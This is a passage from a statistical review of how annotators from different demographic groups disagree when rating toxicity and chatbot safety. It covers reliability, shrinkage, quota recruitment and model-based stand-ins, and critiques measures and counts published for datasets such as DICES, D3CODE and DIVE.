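The last step adjusts for disagreement within the groups, and the result approximates the correlation between the groups' true average ratings of the items. In the two-comment example, cross-group pairs disagree 58% of the time on the same comment and 50% of the time on random ones, so step 3 gives −0.16. Agreement within each group is +0.16, so the final score is −1, which indicates the complete opposition that merging concealed.

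Wong and colleagues tested the score on four million judgments of facial expressions by people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. For "awe", agreement between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but agreement within each city was also low, at about 0.12. The score was therefore 0.69, which means the cities' average judgments were fairly similar. For "contentment", annotators within Mexico City and within Kuala Lumpur agreed fairly well (0.45 and 0.64), but the score between the two cities was −0.06, so their views of which faces looked content were unrelated.

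Prabhakaran and colleagues used the agreement from step 3 in their group association index. For DICES-350, they report agreement of 0.187 among men, 0.160 among women and 0.175 between men and women. Applying step 4 to these figures gives about 1.01; the result can exceed 1 because of estimation error. Men and women in that study therefore seem to have ranked the conversations in almost the same order from safe to unsafe.

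A difference in overall strictness between the groups has little effect on this score. If group A's probability of calling a comment toxic were 0.2 higher than group B's on every comment, with averages of 0.6 and 0.4, the score would still be about 0.92. Researchers should therefore report the score together with the average signed gap. Like the squared gap, the score requires at least two annotators per group on each item.

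### How reliable is the gap on one comment?

Someone who wants to know which comments divide the groups needs many more annotators. The reliability of the observed gaps is

reliability = (variance of true gaps) / (variance of true gaps + sampling variance)

A reliability of 1 means that all the variation in observed gaps comes from real differences between comments, and 0 means that it is all chance. Reliability is also the expected correlation between the observed gaps in two studies that recruit different annotators for the same comments. The table again assumes true gaps with a standard deviation of 0.2 and groups that are close to evenly divided.

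| Annotators per group | Standard error of one gap | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

With two annotators per group, a researcher would make smaller errors by guessing the average gap for every comment than by estimating each gap from the ratings, because the true gaps typically lie only 0.2 from that average. Reliability also depends on how much the true gaps vary. If the true gaps had a standard deviation of 0.1, reliability would be 0.17 with ten annotators per group and 0.50 with fifty.

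Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out that averages over several people are much more reliable than single ratings. In two repetitions of a study in which people judged the similarity of 353 pairs of words, reliability rose from 0.574 with one rating per pair to 0.940 with thirteen. An old formula from psychology, the Spearman-Brown formula, predicts such increases:

reliability with k ratings = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

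Here r is the reliability of one rating. The formula also gives the gap reliabilities in the table above if r is instead 0.074, the reliability of a gap based on one annotator from each group.

A dataset can have reliable average ratings even if its measured gaps between groups are unreliable. Wong and colleagues report that agreement between individual annotators is typically 0.2 to 0.4 for toxicity. If r is 0.3, the average of ten ratings has a reliability of 0.81. If five of those ten annotators come from each group, the gap has a reliability of only 0.29 under the assumptions in the table. Publishing only the reliability of the averages could therefore give the false impression that the dataset is good enough for comparing groups.

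Low reliability also makes striking examples easy to find. Suppose the groups have identical views and are evenly divided on every comment. With two annotators per group, both annotators in one group will disagree with both in the other on 12.5% of comments. If the true gaps between groups have a standard deviation of 0.2, this rises to only about 15.6%. The small excess is evidence that gaps exist, but most of these splits would occur without any gap.

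A larger panel helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Homan and colleagues (2023) describe a DICES-350 conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Of the 104 annotators, 61 called it unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 25 White annotators, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black annotators. This gap of 34 percentage points has a standard error of about 14 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 7 to 60 points. Even if Black and White annotators had identical views on all 350 conversations, we would expect about five conversations to show a gap at least this many standard errors from zero by chance. The history of lynching makes a real difference plausible, but the ratings alone are weaker evidence for it than the percentages suggest.

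### Shrinking noisy gaps

Statisticians can improve estimates for individual comments by moving each observed gap towards the average gap:

shrunk gap = average gap + reliability × (observed gap − average gap)

This adjustment, called shrinkage, helps because the largest observed gaps are usually partly due to chance. If two annotators from A say "toxic", two from B say "not toxic" and the average gap is zero, the observed gap of 1 shrinks to 0.14. With two annotators per group, shrinkage reduces the typical error from 0.50 to 0.19, which is barely better than guessing the average gap for every comment. The typical error falls to 0.15 with ten annotators per group and 0.09 with fifty.

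Researchers can estimate the reliability needed for this calculation from the dataset. It depends on the variance of the true gaps, which they can estimate by subtracting the square of the average gap from the corrected average squared gap. This approach, known as empirical Bayes, uses the ratings on other comments to help interpret the ratings on this one.

Researchers often have reason, before looking at the ratings, to expect larger gaps on some comments than on others, and shrinking every gap towards the same average ignores this. If the average gap between Black and White annotators were zero and the true gaps had a standard deviation of 0.2, the gap on the lynching conversation would shrink from 0.34 to 0.23. But most of the other conversations have nothing to do with racial violence, and it would make more sense to shrink this gap towards the average for conversations that do. Similarly,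 the gaps that Sap and colleagues found between conservatives and liberals are a reason to use separate averages for anti-Black posts and posts in African American English.

Multilevel models can do this kind of shrinkage automatically. Homan and colleagues describe a term that would let the effect of race differ between conversations. The models they report don't include it, although some let the effect of race vary with how harmful experts judged a conversation to be. Their finding that race had no clear effect by itself is therefore about the average across conversations, and there could still be large gaps between racial groups on some of them.

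The formula also works best when the true gaps follow a roughly normal distribution. In the two more recent employer experiments, Kline and Walters found that most employers barely discriminated and a few discriminated heavily. If comments follow the same pattern, the formula will shrink the few large gaps too much. More flexible methods estimate the distribution's shape, but their conclusions about single cases can be fragile. Using data from an experiment in Mexico City that sent each job four applications from women and four from men, Kline and Walters estimated that an employer who called back one woman and no men had at least a 74% chance of discriminating against men. When Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh (2025), in *Reasonable uncertainty*, allowed for sampling error in the estimated distribution, this lower limit fell to 2%. Borrowing information from other employers was much safer when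 an employer's own callbacks gave strong evidence. For employers who called back all four women and no men, the limit fell only from 97% to 88%.

A model can produce confident results from very few annotators if it assumes that members of a group agree. *NUTMEG* assumes that each group has one true label for each item, and that its members always give this label unless they are careless. In simulations with 10% careless answers and a minority group making up 30% of annotators, it recovered the minority's label 92% of the time from five ratings per item. But attentive simulated annotators always gave their group's label, and careless ones gave it half the time by chance, so a single minority annotator's rating already matched the group's label about 95% of the time.

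NUTMEG estimates one true label per group for each comment, though its creators acknowledge that real groups are rarely so united. If 60% of a group would call a comment toxic, the model would still estimate a single label and treat the 40% who disagree as careless. In tests on real ratings, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted politeness ratings better than those trained on the alternatives, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness.

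## Small groups and how annotators are recruited

The figures for annotators per group assume that a study can get that many people from each group to rate each item. In most datasets, items go to whoever signs up, so the number of annotators from a small group varies by chance from one item to the next, and the total K is a poor guide to that number.

### What random assignment delivers

If a group makes up a share q of the pool, the chance that K randomly assigned annotators include nobody from it is (1 − q)^K. The binomial formula gives the chance of including one, two or more. The table shows these chances for groups in Kumar and colleagues' participant table.

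| Group | Share of participants | Five annotators: none | Five: at least two | Five: at least three | Twenty: at least three | Annotators needed for ten from the group, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic minority | 29% | 18% | 45% | 15% | 96% | 34 |
| Conservative | 27% | 21% | 41% | 13% | 94% | 37 |
| LGBTQ+ | 16% | 42% | 18% | 3% | 64% | 63 |
| 65 or older | 3% | 86% | 0.8% | 0.03% | 2% | 333 |
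| Nonbinary | 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The last column understates the problem because it gives averages. If 63 people rated every comment, 44% of comments would have fewer than ten LGBTQ+ annotators. To be 95% sure of getting at least ten on a given comment, a researcher would need about 95 people.

Kumar and colleagues gave each panel of five annotators a block of twenty comments, so a group missing from a panel is missing from all twenty. The 107,620 comments form 5,381 blocks, and about 2,250 of these would have no LGBTQ+ annotator. This figure is somewhat uncertain because 17,280 participants filled 26,905 places, so many people rated more than one block. If LGBTQ+ participants came back more or less often than others, their share of the ratings differs from 16%.

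A very large dataset can partly make up for this. An unbiased estimate of the typical size of a gap requires two annotators from each group on the same comment, and about 18% of comments, or roughly 19,400, would have two or three LGBTQ+ annotators among their five. If ratings were independent, about 950 such comments would be enough to detect typical gaps of 0.2. But the 19,400 comments come from only about 970 blocks, so they carry less information than the same number of independent comments would. For nonbinary annotators, the same calculation gives about five blocks.

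### Fixing the numbers in advance

Recruiting by quota fixes the number of annotators from each group instead of leaving it to chance, and it can also measure the gap between groups more precisely with the same number of ratings. If both groups are about equally divided internally, the variance of the gap on one item is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)K), where K is the number of annotators and q is the share who belong to one group. The variance is lowest when the groups are the same size, so keeping the pool's natural proportions takes 1/(4q(1 − q)) times as many annotators as equal groups for the same precision. This factor is 1.2 for a group with a 29% share and 1.9 for one with 16%, but it is 25 for one with 1%, which makes quotas nearly essential for very small groups.

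Finding annotators from a small group still costs money. A researcher who wants ten LGBTQ+ annotators from a pool like that of Kumar and colleagues has to screen about 63 people, with or without a quota. With a quota, the other 53 answer a short questionnaire instead of rating comments, and the ten who qualify can each rate many items.

Sap and colleagues used a screening survey of this kind to recruit two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators for each of 571 posts. This quota did not control how many people each group contained overall. About 35 Black annotators supplied a third of the ratings, roughly 33 each, while about 131 white annotators supplied the rest, roughly 17 each. One unusually strict Black annotator could therefore affect the results much more than one unusually strict white annotator. The quota also did not specify the politics of Black annotators,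 so it balanced conservatives and liberals only among white annotators.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, used larger quotas. They had a contractor recruit three separate pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five annotators from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments, for 15 ratings per comment and 382,500 in total. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither.

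The average gaps between pools were small. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and the control and African American pools did not differ significantly. On individual comments, however, the pools often differed, and in both directions. On a four-point scale, the average ratings of the African American and control pools were at least one point apart on 12.4% of comments, and those of the LGBTQ and control pools were at least one point apart on 12.5%.

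Some of these differences are due to chance. If opinion on a comment is evenly split between "toxic" and "not toxic", two panels of five people from the same pool will differ by at least one point about 11% of the time. Most comments divide people less than that, so the 12% probably includes real gaps, but five ratings per pool are too few to show which gaps are real. Goyal and colleagues also found that 71% of the comments with large differences mentioned one of the two identity groups, compared with about 49% of those with none. Two thirds of all comments came from the samples that mention these groups, so 71% is only slightly more than one would expect.

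The confidence intervals around the average gaps also look too narrow. Goyal and colleagues report hundreds of annotators, so each must have rated several hundred comments on average. Their regression's overall test has three degrees of freedom, far too few for a separate term for each annotator. A few strict annotators in the LGBTQ pool might account for the odds of 0.957.

### Screening can remove the disagreement

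The contractor chose annotators who did best on a test of 50 questions with set answers, and excluded anyone who scored below 75%. Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about the two identity groups out of the test to avoid imposing an answer on them. The test still favours people who share the researchers' general idea of toxicity, which may make the pools more alike than the populations they come from.

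Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, propose a way of selecting annotators that carries a greater risk of excluding people who disagree. They measure how well each person's ratings track the severity of violations, and suggest selecting the people from every group whose ratings track it best. Severity has no independent measure, so they compare each person's ratings with those of either trained raters or the rest of the crowd. When they used the crowd, groups of Black annotators scored lowest. Selecting the Black annotators who best match everyone else would raise those groups' scores by removing the disagreement that the study is meant to measure. Mishra and colleagues do say that nobody should use their scores to exclude whole groups.

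Quotas also change what the overall average means. In Sap and colleagues' design, Black annotators gave a third of the ratings, while African Americans were 13.4% of the US population by the figure Goyal and colleagues used. A researcher who wants a label for the general public therefore has to weight each group's average by its share of the population.

### Combinations of traits

A group's share of annotators shrinks quickly when the group is defined by more than one trait. If being LGBTQ+ and belonging to a racial or ethnic minority were unrelated among the participants of Kumar and colleagues, 4.6% of them would be both. About 79% of comments would then have no such annotator among their five, and each comment would need about 215 annotators to include ten from this group on average.

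When quotas combine several characteristics, the number of groups to recruit multiplies. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. Their dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 pairs of a prompt and an AI-generated image. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants, 637 people remained, each of whom had rated about 50 pairs for harmfulness.

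Each pair has about 32 ratings, including about 16 from each gender, 11 from each age group and six from each ethnic group. This is an efficient way to study the traits separately, because every rating counts towards all three comparisons. But there is only about one rating for each combination of gender, age and ethnicity, which is far too few to study the combinations on a single image. Ten people from every combination would mean 300 ratings per pair. At the $22.50 that Rastogi and colleagues paid for rating about 50 pairs, the whole set would cost about $135,000.

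When all the images are pooled, combinations of traits show differences that single traits hide. Black annotators as a whole scored 1.12 on the group association index, so they agreed slightly more among themselves than with others. Those aged 18 to 27 scored 1.39 and those aged 28 to 43 scored 1.30, but those aged 44 and over scored only 1.06. Each of these three age groups has about 42 people, many more than the nine White men in DICES-350.

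A researcher may also want to know whether a gap differs between subgroups, for example whether Black and White women differ more than Black and White men do. This requires comparing two gaps, each measured with half the annotators. With the same total number of annotators, the estimated difference between the two gaps has four times the variance of the estimated overall gap between Black and White annotators, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many annotators.

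Rastogi and colleagues also tried to identify individual images that one group would flag and others would not. They drew five ratings from the group and five from everyone else, compared each average with a threshold, and repeated this 100 times. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each had 24 to 28 images, out of 450 in the "bias" category, that they flagged and the others considered safe in at least half of the draws. An ethnic group has only about six ratings per image, so most of the repeated draws use nearly the same people and cannot show how six others would have responded.

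### How a group's share affects recovered labels

In simulations, *NUTMEG* reached 92% accuracy with five annotators per item when the minority group made up 30% of annotators, but when the minority made up 10%, it did not reach 92% even with fifteen per item. Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators and 500 items with two possible labels, and the minority's true label differed from the majority's on 20% of the items. They kept careless answers at 10% and varied the minority's share of annotators from 10% to 50% and the number of annotators per item from 3 to 15.

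The 92% is less impressive than it sounds because the groups agree on 80% of items, so always using the majority's label would already be right about 80% of the time. A simple rule does about as well as the model. It uses a minority annotator's label if there is one, which is right 95% of the time in this simulation, and the majority's label otherwise. The table shows how this rule would perform.

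| Minority share | Annotators per item | Items with no minority annotator | Correct on all items | Correct where the groups differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 17% | 92% | 79% |
| 10% | 5 | 59% | 86% | 39% |
| 10% | 15 | 21% | 92% | 75% |

The last column matters most for measuring disagreement, and it depends almost entirely on whether anyone from the minority rated the item. At a 10% share, five annotators per item would miss most of the items on which the groups differ, even though 86% of the labels would be correct overall. Ivey and colleagues advise covering each group well instead of simply buying more annotations.

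### Asking outsiders to guess

If members of a group are hard to find, researchers can ask other people what the group would think. Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this for women and men in *Exploring the Cost-Effectiveness of Perspective Taking in Crowdsourcing Subjective Assessment*. They first collected about 54 ratings from each gender on each of 120 comments, half aimed at women and half at men, and treated the share of each gender that called a comment toxic as the true value. They then asked 258 other people to estimate what percentage of women, of men or of both would call each comment toxic.

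Each guess is a percentage, so it carries more information than a yes or no, and averages of guesses varied less than averages of direct ratings. But the guesses were biased, since people tended to underestimate how many would object to toxic comments and overestimate how many would object to harmless ones. When all annotators cost the same, direct ratings gave more accurate estimates at every budget.

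The guesses did better than ratings from group members when those ratings were expensive and the budget was small. For example, when a woman's rating cost ten times as much as a man's guess, ten guesses from men estimated the women's share more accurately than one woman's rating. Asking people to estimate both genders' views at once reduced the bias.

Collecting more direct ratings keeps reducing the error, but collecting more guesses cannot remove a bias that the guessers share. If the average guess on an evenly divided comment is off by 20 percentage points, seven direct ratings have a lower expected squared error than any number of guesses, because 0.25/7 is less than 0.2². If the average guess is off by ten points, 26 direct ratings are needed.

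Duan and colleagues got their best results on small budgets by combining many guesses with one to three direct ratings per comment, using an algorithm that estimates each guesser's bias. This method still requires group members to rate every comment. They chose the algorithm's settings by cross-validation, so a new study would presumably need some comments whose true shares are already known.

Gender is also a favourable test, since nearly everyone knows many women and men. People may have a much poorer idea of what nonbinary people think, and a substitute would be most useful for groups like this. Duan and colleagues tested estimates of each gender's share, not of the gap between them. The gap will come out too small if guessers pull both shares towards the middle, and it could come out too large if they rely on stereotypes. Duan and colleagues do not recommend replacing a group's own ratings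 with guesses.

### Predicting the missing ratings

A model trained on existing ratings can also estimate missing ones. Fleisig and colleagues used data from Kumar and colleagues to train a language model that predicts a person's rating from the comment, the person's demographic traits and their answers to questions about online content. A second model predicts which group the comment targets. Together, the two models predict how members of that group would rate the comment.

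The predictions of the targeted group's mean rating were off by an average of 0.59 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.76 for a baseline that ignores who is rating. For individual members' ratings, the error fell from 0.89 to 0.73. These are clear improvements, but the test also has few raters from the targeted group. With five annotators per comment, the group's "mean rating" is often one person's rating. The 0.59 therefore includes noise from that small sample as well as the model's error, so it does not show how close the predictions are to the group's true average.

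It is also unclear how much the model learned about groups. Models given just one trait did no better than a model given only the text. Across all annotators, the error was 0.88 with text alone, 0.88 with race and 1.0 with LGBTQ+ status. Only the full profile of traits and survey answers reduced the error, to 0.69. Fewer than 9% of these profiles belonged to more than one person, so a profile usually identifies one person. If some of a person's twenty ratings were in the training data, the model could have learned that person's rating habits. Orlikowski and colleagues found that group membership added little to predictions on a sample of the same dataset.

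Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that the training data tends to include few members of targeted groups, which makes their ratings harder to predict. The second model, which identifies the groups a comment targets, also makes errors. In a check of 100 comments, it named exactly the right groups for 58% and at least partly the right ones for 81%. When it names the wrong group, even an accurate prediction of that group's ratings doesn't measure the gap of interest.

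### Sending annotators where disagreement is likely

In *Everyone's Voice Matters*, Wan, Kim and Kang (2023) propose using a model to reduce the number of human ratings needed, rather than to replace them. They trained the model to predict how much annotators will disagree about a text, and suggest assigning one or two annotators where it predicts little disagreement and five or more where it predicts a lot. To find texts on which the choice of annotators matters, they also ran the model with 140 invented annotator profiles, covering every combination of four genders, seven ethnic groups and five age bands. They did not test whether these steps save money or reveal more group differences.

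Even perfect predictions would only modestly reduce the number of ratings needed to estimate an average over many comments. If opinion is split 95% to 5% on half the comments and evenly on the rest, the best allocation assigns annotators to each comment in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of opinion on one side. This allocation reaches the same average sampling variance as an equal allocation with about 13% fewer ratings. The method is more promising for someone who wants precise figures only for divided comments.

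The model's predictions also depend on data with few annotators. One of the two datasets with demographic information has three annotators per post. If one person in five would object to a post, three annotators will be unanimous 52% of the time, and the model is then trained to treat the post as uncontroversial. In that dataset, 82% of annotators were White, 4% were Black and 1% were nonbinary, so predictions for many of the 140 profiles must rest on almost no ratings from people who fit those profiles. If the model predicts little disagreement about a comment that offends only a small group, the comment could be assigned only one or two annotators, who would probably not belong to that group.

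The evidence is also mixed on whether demographic traits improve the predictions. On the same dataset, Wan and colleagues got a mean squared error of 0.086 from the text alone and about the same when they added the traits of all three annotators. The error fell to 0.033 when they gave the model one annotator's traits at a time. But this format repeats each post three times with the same disagreement score. If copies of a post ended up in both the training and the test data, the model could have reached the lower error by memorising the post's score.

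### Language models as stand-ins

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether a language model can rate items as members of a group would, without being trained on that group's ratings. They gave Gemma, an open model from Google with four billion parameters, the same instructions as the human annotators and told it to answer as, for example, an Asian woman aged 44 or over. They compared its scores with the ratings of real people with that combination of traits, using Kendall's tau, a measure of correlation between two rankings.

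The average correlation was 0.23 with demographic information and 0.024 without it. Adding examples of ratings made almost no difference. The near-zero baseline makes the improvement hard to interpret, because any model that can rate images should agree somewhat with people from any group. Perhaps the demographic instructions simply improved the model's ratings overall. The correlations were also similar for every group, from 0.216 for people aged 44 and over to 0.252 for those aged 18 to 27. A more convincing test would check whether the model predicts Black annotators' ratings better when told to answer as a Black person than as a White person.

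Rastogi and colleagues call the performance low, but individual ratings are noisy. Annotators in DIVE agreed only weakly with one another (a reliability of 0.24), so even exact predictions of each group's average would not correlate strongly with individual ratings. Gemma was also small compared with the best models of 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

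A weak stand-in could still help if researchers used it alongside human ratings. They could have the model rate every item, collect ratings from members of the group on some of the items, and use those ratings to correct the model's average. Because the correction comes from people, the model's bias does not carry over into the result, provided that the items people rate are a random sample. The number of ratings saved depends on how well the model's scores match the human ratings. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.23 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.35, which would reduce the variance due to individual ratings by about an eighth. A study that needed 80 ratings from a group, each from a different person, could then use about 70.

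## Comparing datasets with different numbers of annotators

Two datasets can have different disagreement figures because their annotators hold different opinions or because they have different numbers of annotators per item. Toxicity and safety datasets have from one to several thousand annotators per item, and many common statistics rise or fall with that number even if opinions stay the same.

### Five layouts

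Four of the datasets in the table are familiar. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth, which Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed under the name D3.

| Dataset | Items | Annotators per item | Recruitment | Scale | How the researchers chose items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 107,620 comments | 5 | 17,280 US Mechanical Turk workers | Five points, toxicity | More from the ranges of Perspective's score where people disagreed most |
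| Sap and colleagues, larger set | 571 posts | 6 planned, 3 to 12 in practice | 173 Mechanical Turk workers, with quotas by race and politics | Five points, offensiveness and racism | Anti-Black posts and posts in African American English, some of them vulgar |
| DICES-350 | 350 chatbot conversations | 104 (123 before exclusions) | US pool, balanced by race and age | Safe, unsafe or unsure | Adversarial conversations, half with an earlier label of "unsafe" |
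| DICES-990 | 990 chatbot conversations | 69 to 76 before exclusions | 173 people in the US and India | Safe, unsafe or unsure | Adversarial conversations, stratified by how adversarial they were |
| D3CODE | 4,554 comments | At least 24, average 33 | 4,309 people in 21 countries, with quotas by region, gender and age | Five points, offensiveness | Half likely to divide people, 40% mentioning a social group, 10% with moral sentiment |

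Published counts for these datasets often conflict. Aroyo and colleagues give 60 to 70 annotators per conversation for DICES-990, but the dataset's 72,104 rows average about 73 for each of its 990 conversations. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can simulate human answers, reports an average of 72. The rows include ratings from 13 annotators whom Aroyo and colleagues dropped for poor work. If those 13 rated as many conversations as everyone else, the average without them would be about 67, so both the 60 to 70 range and the higher averages can be right.

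Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos mix up the two DICES datasets in their overview table and again in the text of an appendix, although a table in the same appendix has them the right way round. They list 626 posts for Sap and colleagues in one table and 585 in the other, but the original has 571. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024), which uses the same data to test language models as annotators, gives 12 posts for Sap and colleagues' smaller study, but the original paper prints all 15.

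Each comment in D3CODE was guaranteed at least 24 annotators, three from each of eight regions, but the average was higher. The 4,309 annotators each saw 40 items, five of which were control questions, so they gave about 150,800 ratings in total. Prabhakaran and colleagues count 150,702, an average of 33 per comment and about four from each region.

The figures for Kumar and colleagues are harder to reconcile. If each of the 17,280 participants had rated one batch of twenty comments, there would be 345,600 ratings, or 3.2 per comment. Five per comment requires 538,100 ratings, an average of 31 per person. Some people did rate more than one batch, but in the sample that Orlikowski and colleagues drew, people averaged only 22 ratings and none gave more than 120. That sample has 5,002 people for 22,360 comments, and at that rate the full dataset would need about 24,000 people. Either some people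 outside the sample rated far more batches, or the published number of participants is too low. The figure of five ratings per comment is reliable, since Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found at least five on each of 20,000 comments.

One of those comments had 650 ratings, which they consider a probable data error. A likely cause is that they merged comments with identical text. At five ratings per comment, 650 ratings would come from 130 copies, and a short, common comment could easily appear that often in a collection from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Merging could also explain why they count 106,035 comments in the whole dataset, 1,585 fewer than Kumar and colleagues.

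### Statistics that change with K

The simplest measure of disagreement is the share of items on which at least one annotator differs from the rest. If a share p of all possible annotators would call a comment toxic, K annotators will show some disagreement with probability

1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

This statistic grows with the number of annotators per item (K) unless everyone agrees. The table shows it for a comment that 10% of people would call toxic, along with two other common statistics.

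| Annotators | Some disagreement, if 10% would say "toxic" | Majority says "toxic", if 40% would | Average share giving the commonest answer, if opinion is evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 32% | 0.69 |
| 6 | 47% | 18% | 0.66 |
| 33 | 97% | 12% | 0.57 |
| 73 | over 99.9% | 4% | 0.55 |
| 104 | over 99.9% | 2% | 0.54 |

Kumar and colleagues found some disagreement on 85% of comments, but this percentage depends on the number of annotators per comment. With 73 annotators, it would probably have been close to 100%, so it can't be compared with the corresponding percentage from DICES.

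In *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) relabelled 100 posts from HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the posts, but all five agreed on only 56%. The rate fell because more annotators had to agree, even though none of them changed their labels.

Majority labels also depend on K, and annotators can tie when K is even. With six annotators, the comment in the third column has a tied vote 28% of the time, so the share of toxic labels depends on how researchers break ties.

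The share of annotators giving the most common answer is more sensitive to the number of annotators than Krippendorff's alpha is. The share falls steadily as K grows, as the last column of the table shows, while alpha uses the average disagreement per pair, which extra pairs do not systematically raise. Prabhakaran and colleagues, however, suggest that agreement scores based on pairs may be low in large groups because more pairs can disagree, and they consider the share less sensitive to this. Their significance tests avoid the effect of group size because each shuffled group has the same size as the real one. Group size does affect comparisons of the raw shares between datasets, or between 13 multiracial and 25 White annotators.

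Kumar and colleagues also report the variance of each comment's ratings. They coded the ratings from 0 to 4 and give 4.8 as the largest possible variance, for two ratings of 4 and three of 0. Dividing the sum of the squared distances from the mean by K would give 3.84 for that panel, so they must have divided by K − 1. With that divisor, the expected variance is the same for five annotators as for a hundred.

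The correction works for the average over comments, but not for every summary of the variances. Kumar and colleagues report that 7.5% of comments had a variance of at least 3.0. Suppose one person in five would rate a comment 4 and everyone else 0, which makes the true variance 2.56. With five annotators, the observed variance exceeds 3.0 whenever the panel disagrees at all, which happens 67% of the time. With 73 annotators, it exceeds 3.0 about 20% of the time. Estimates from small panels are more spread out, so more of them land above any high threshold. For the same reason, the median variance of 0.8 in Kumar and colleagues' data also depends on the number of annotators per comment.

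### When K depends on the content

The number of annotators per item (K) can also vary within a dataset. Google's Jigsaw unit released about two million comments from a defunct news commenting platform. According to *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023), up to ten people rated each comment, though more than ten rated some. Arhin and colleagues found between 3 and 4,936 annotators per comment in a version of 1.8 million comments. They counted a comment as offensive if at least half of its annotators called it toxic.

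| Annotators per comment | Comments | Share counted as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,185,412 | 0.3% |
| 5 to 10 | 542,226 | 11% |
| 11 to 20 | 1,333 | 25% |
| 21 to 50 | 5,874 | 42% |
| 51 to 75 | 54,084 | 72% |
| 76 to 100 | 14,561 | 85% |
| More than 1,000 | 1,235 | 56% |

Comments with many annotators are labeled toxic more often than comments with few, and chance does not explain the difference. If 30% of people would call a comment toxic, at least two of four annotators will do so 35% of the time, while at least thirty of sixty will do so about one time in a thousand. For comments that most people find harmless, chance therefore produces more toxic labels when there are fewer annotators. The comments with many annotators must therefore be different in content. A researcher who keeps only the comments with fifty or more ratings, to compare groups reliably, will end up with a mostly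 toxic sample.

The link between K and content is even stronger in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a set of 45,318 social media posts. Arhin and colleagues counted 8,869 posts with four or more annotators, and all but 16 of them are offensive.

If one of three annotators calls a comment toxic, it scores 0.33. Arhin and colleagues worry that this makes it look worse than a comment that 100 of 1,000 annotators call toxic, which scores 0.10. Neither score is biased, but the first is very imprecise. One in three is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 91%, while 100 in 1,000 is compatible with roughly 8% to 12%. Publishing the number of ratings beside each score would let users see this difference in precision.

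### Inherent polarization

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos report a difference between datasets that they call inherent polarization, meaning polarization that no grouping of the annotators could explain, whether by a known trait or an unknown one. For each comment, they look for the group of at least three annotators with the lowest nDFU, the score that measures separate peaks in a set of ratings. If even the most united group scores above zero, the remaining polarization is inherent:

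inherent polarization = lowest nDFU among all groups of three or more annotators

Five annotators can form 16 such groups and six can form 42, so it is easy to check them all. For panels of ten or more, the search used 1,000 random splits instead.

They found inherent polarization in the Kumar and Sap datasets but none in DICES. They explain that a small panel may lack members of the unknown group that would account for the split. They then repeated the search on random subsets of 5 to 50 DICES annotators and still found no inherent polarization. At face value, this suggests that the number of annotators does not fully explain the difference, and they note that the DICES conversations are also less polarized.

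But the subsets had to give this result, because DICES ratings have only three possible answers. If five ratings include all three answers, a subset with one of each has a flat histogram and therefore an nDFU of zero. If they include only one or two answers, at least three ratings are identical, and those ratings also have an nDFU of zero. Every set of five or more DICES ratings therefore contains a subset with no polarization, however much the annotators disagree.

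On a five-point scale, the same is true of any seven ratings. With five ratings, the lowest score is above zero only if all the ratings are 1, 3 or 5, with two people at each of two points and one at the third. Even the ratings 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 don't qualify, because the three people who chose 5 agree perfectly. So K is indeed only part of the cause. The other part is the number of answers on the scale, and the check doesn't measure how polarized the conversations are.

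Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos say that a large part of the Kumar comments have polarization that no group explains, which is surprising if only this one pattern can produce it. Their calculation may differ from the published formula. For example, if they required every annotator to be in a group of at least three, a panel of five could not be divided, and its inherent polarization would equal its overall nDFU.

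The evidence is too weak to support their conclusion that inherent polarization sets a hard limit on what researchers can learn from polarized comments. On a large panel, researchers can always find three people who gave the same answer, even if those people have nothing else in common. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a trait explains the disagreement, and a score above zero on a panel of five mainly reflects the panel's small size.

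### Apunim scores in four datasets

Apunim compares polarization within a group to polarization within random groups of the same size. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos say it allows quantitative comparisons across datasets, and they applied it to four datasets. In the table, an asterisk marks scores they found significant at the 0.05 level.

| Group | DICES-350 | DICES-990 | Kumar | Sap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
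| African American | −0.043* | 0.091* | 0.207* | not reported |
| Asian | 0.066* | 0.011 | 0.073 | not reported |
| White | −0.020 | −0.120* | −0.044 | 0.000 |
| Men | −0.019 | 0.028* | 0.042 | 0.091* |
| Women | 0.022 | −0.025* | −0.037 | −0.244* |

The paper describes a consistent pattern linking polarization to ethnicity, particularly among African American annotators. This group's scores are significant in three datasets, but they differ in sign. By the formula, which gives a positive score when a group is more divided than random groups, African American annotators were slightly more united than chance in DICES-350 and more divided in the other two. The paper's own interpretation reverses these readings, but the datasets still contradict each other.

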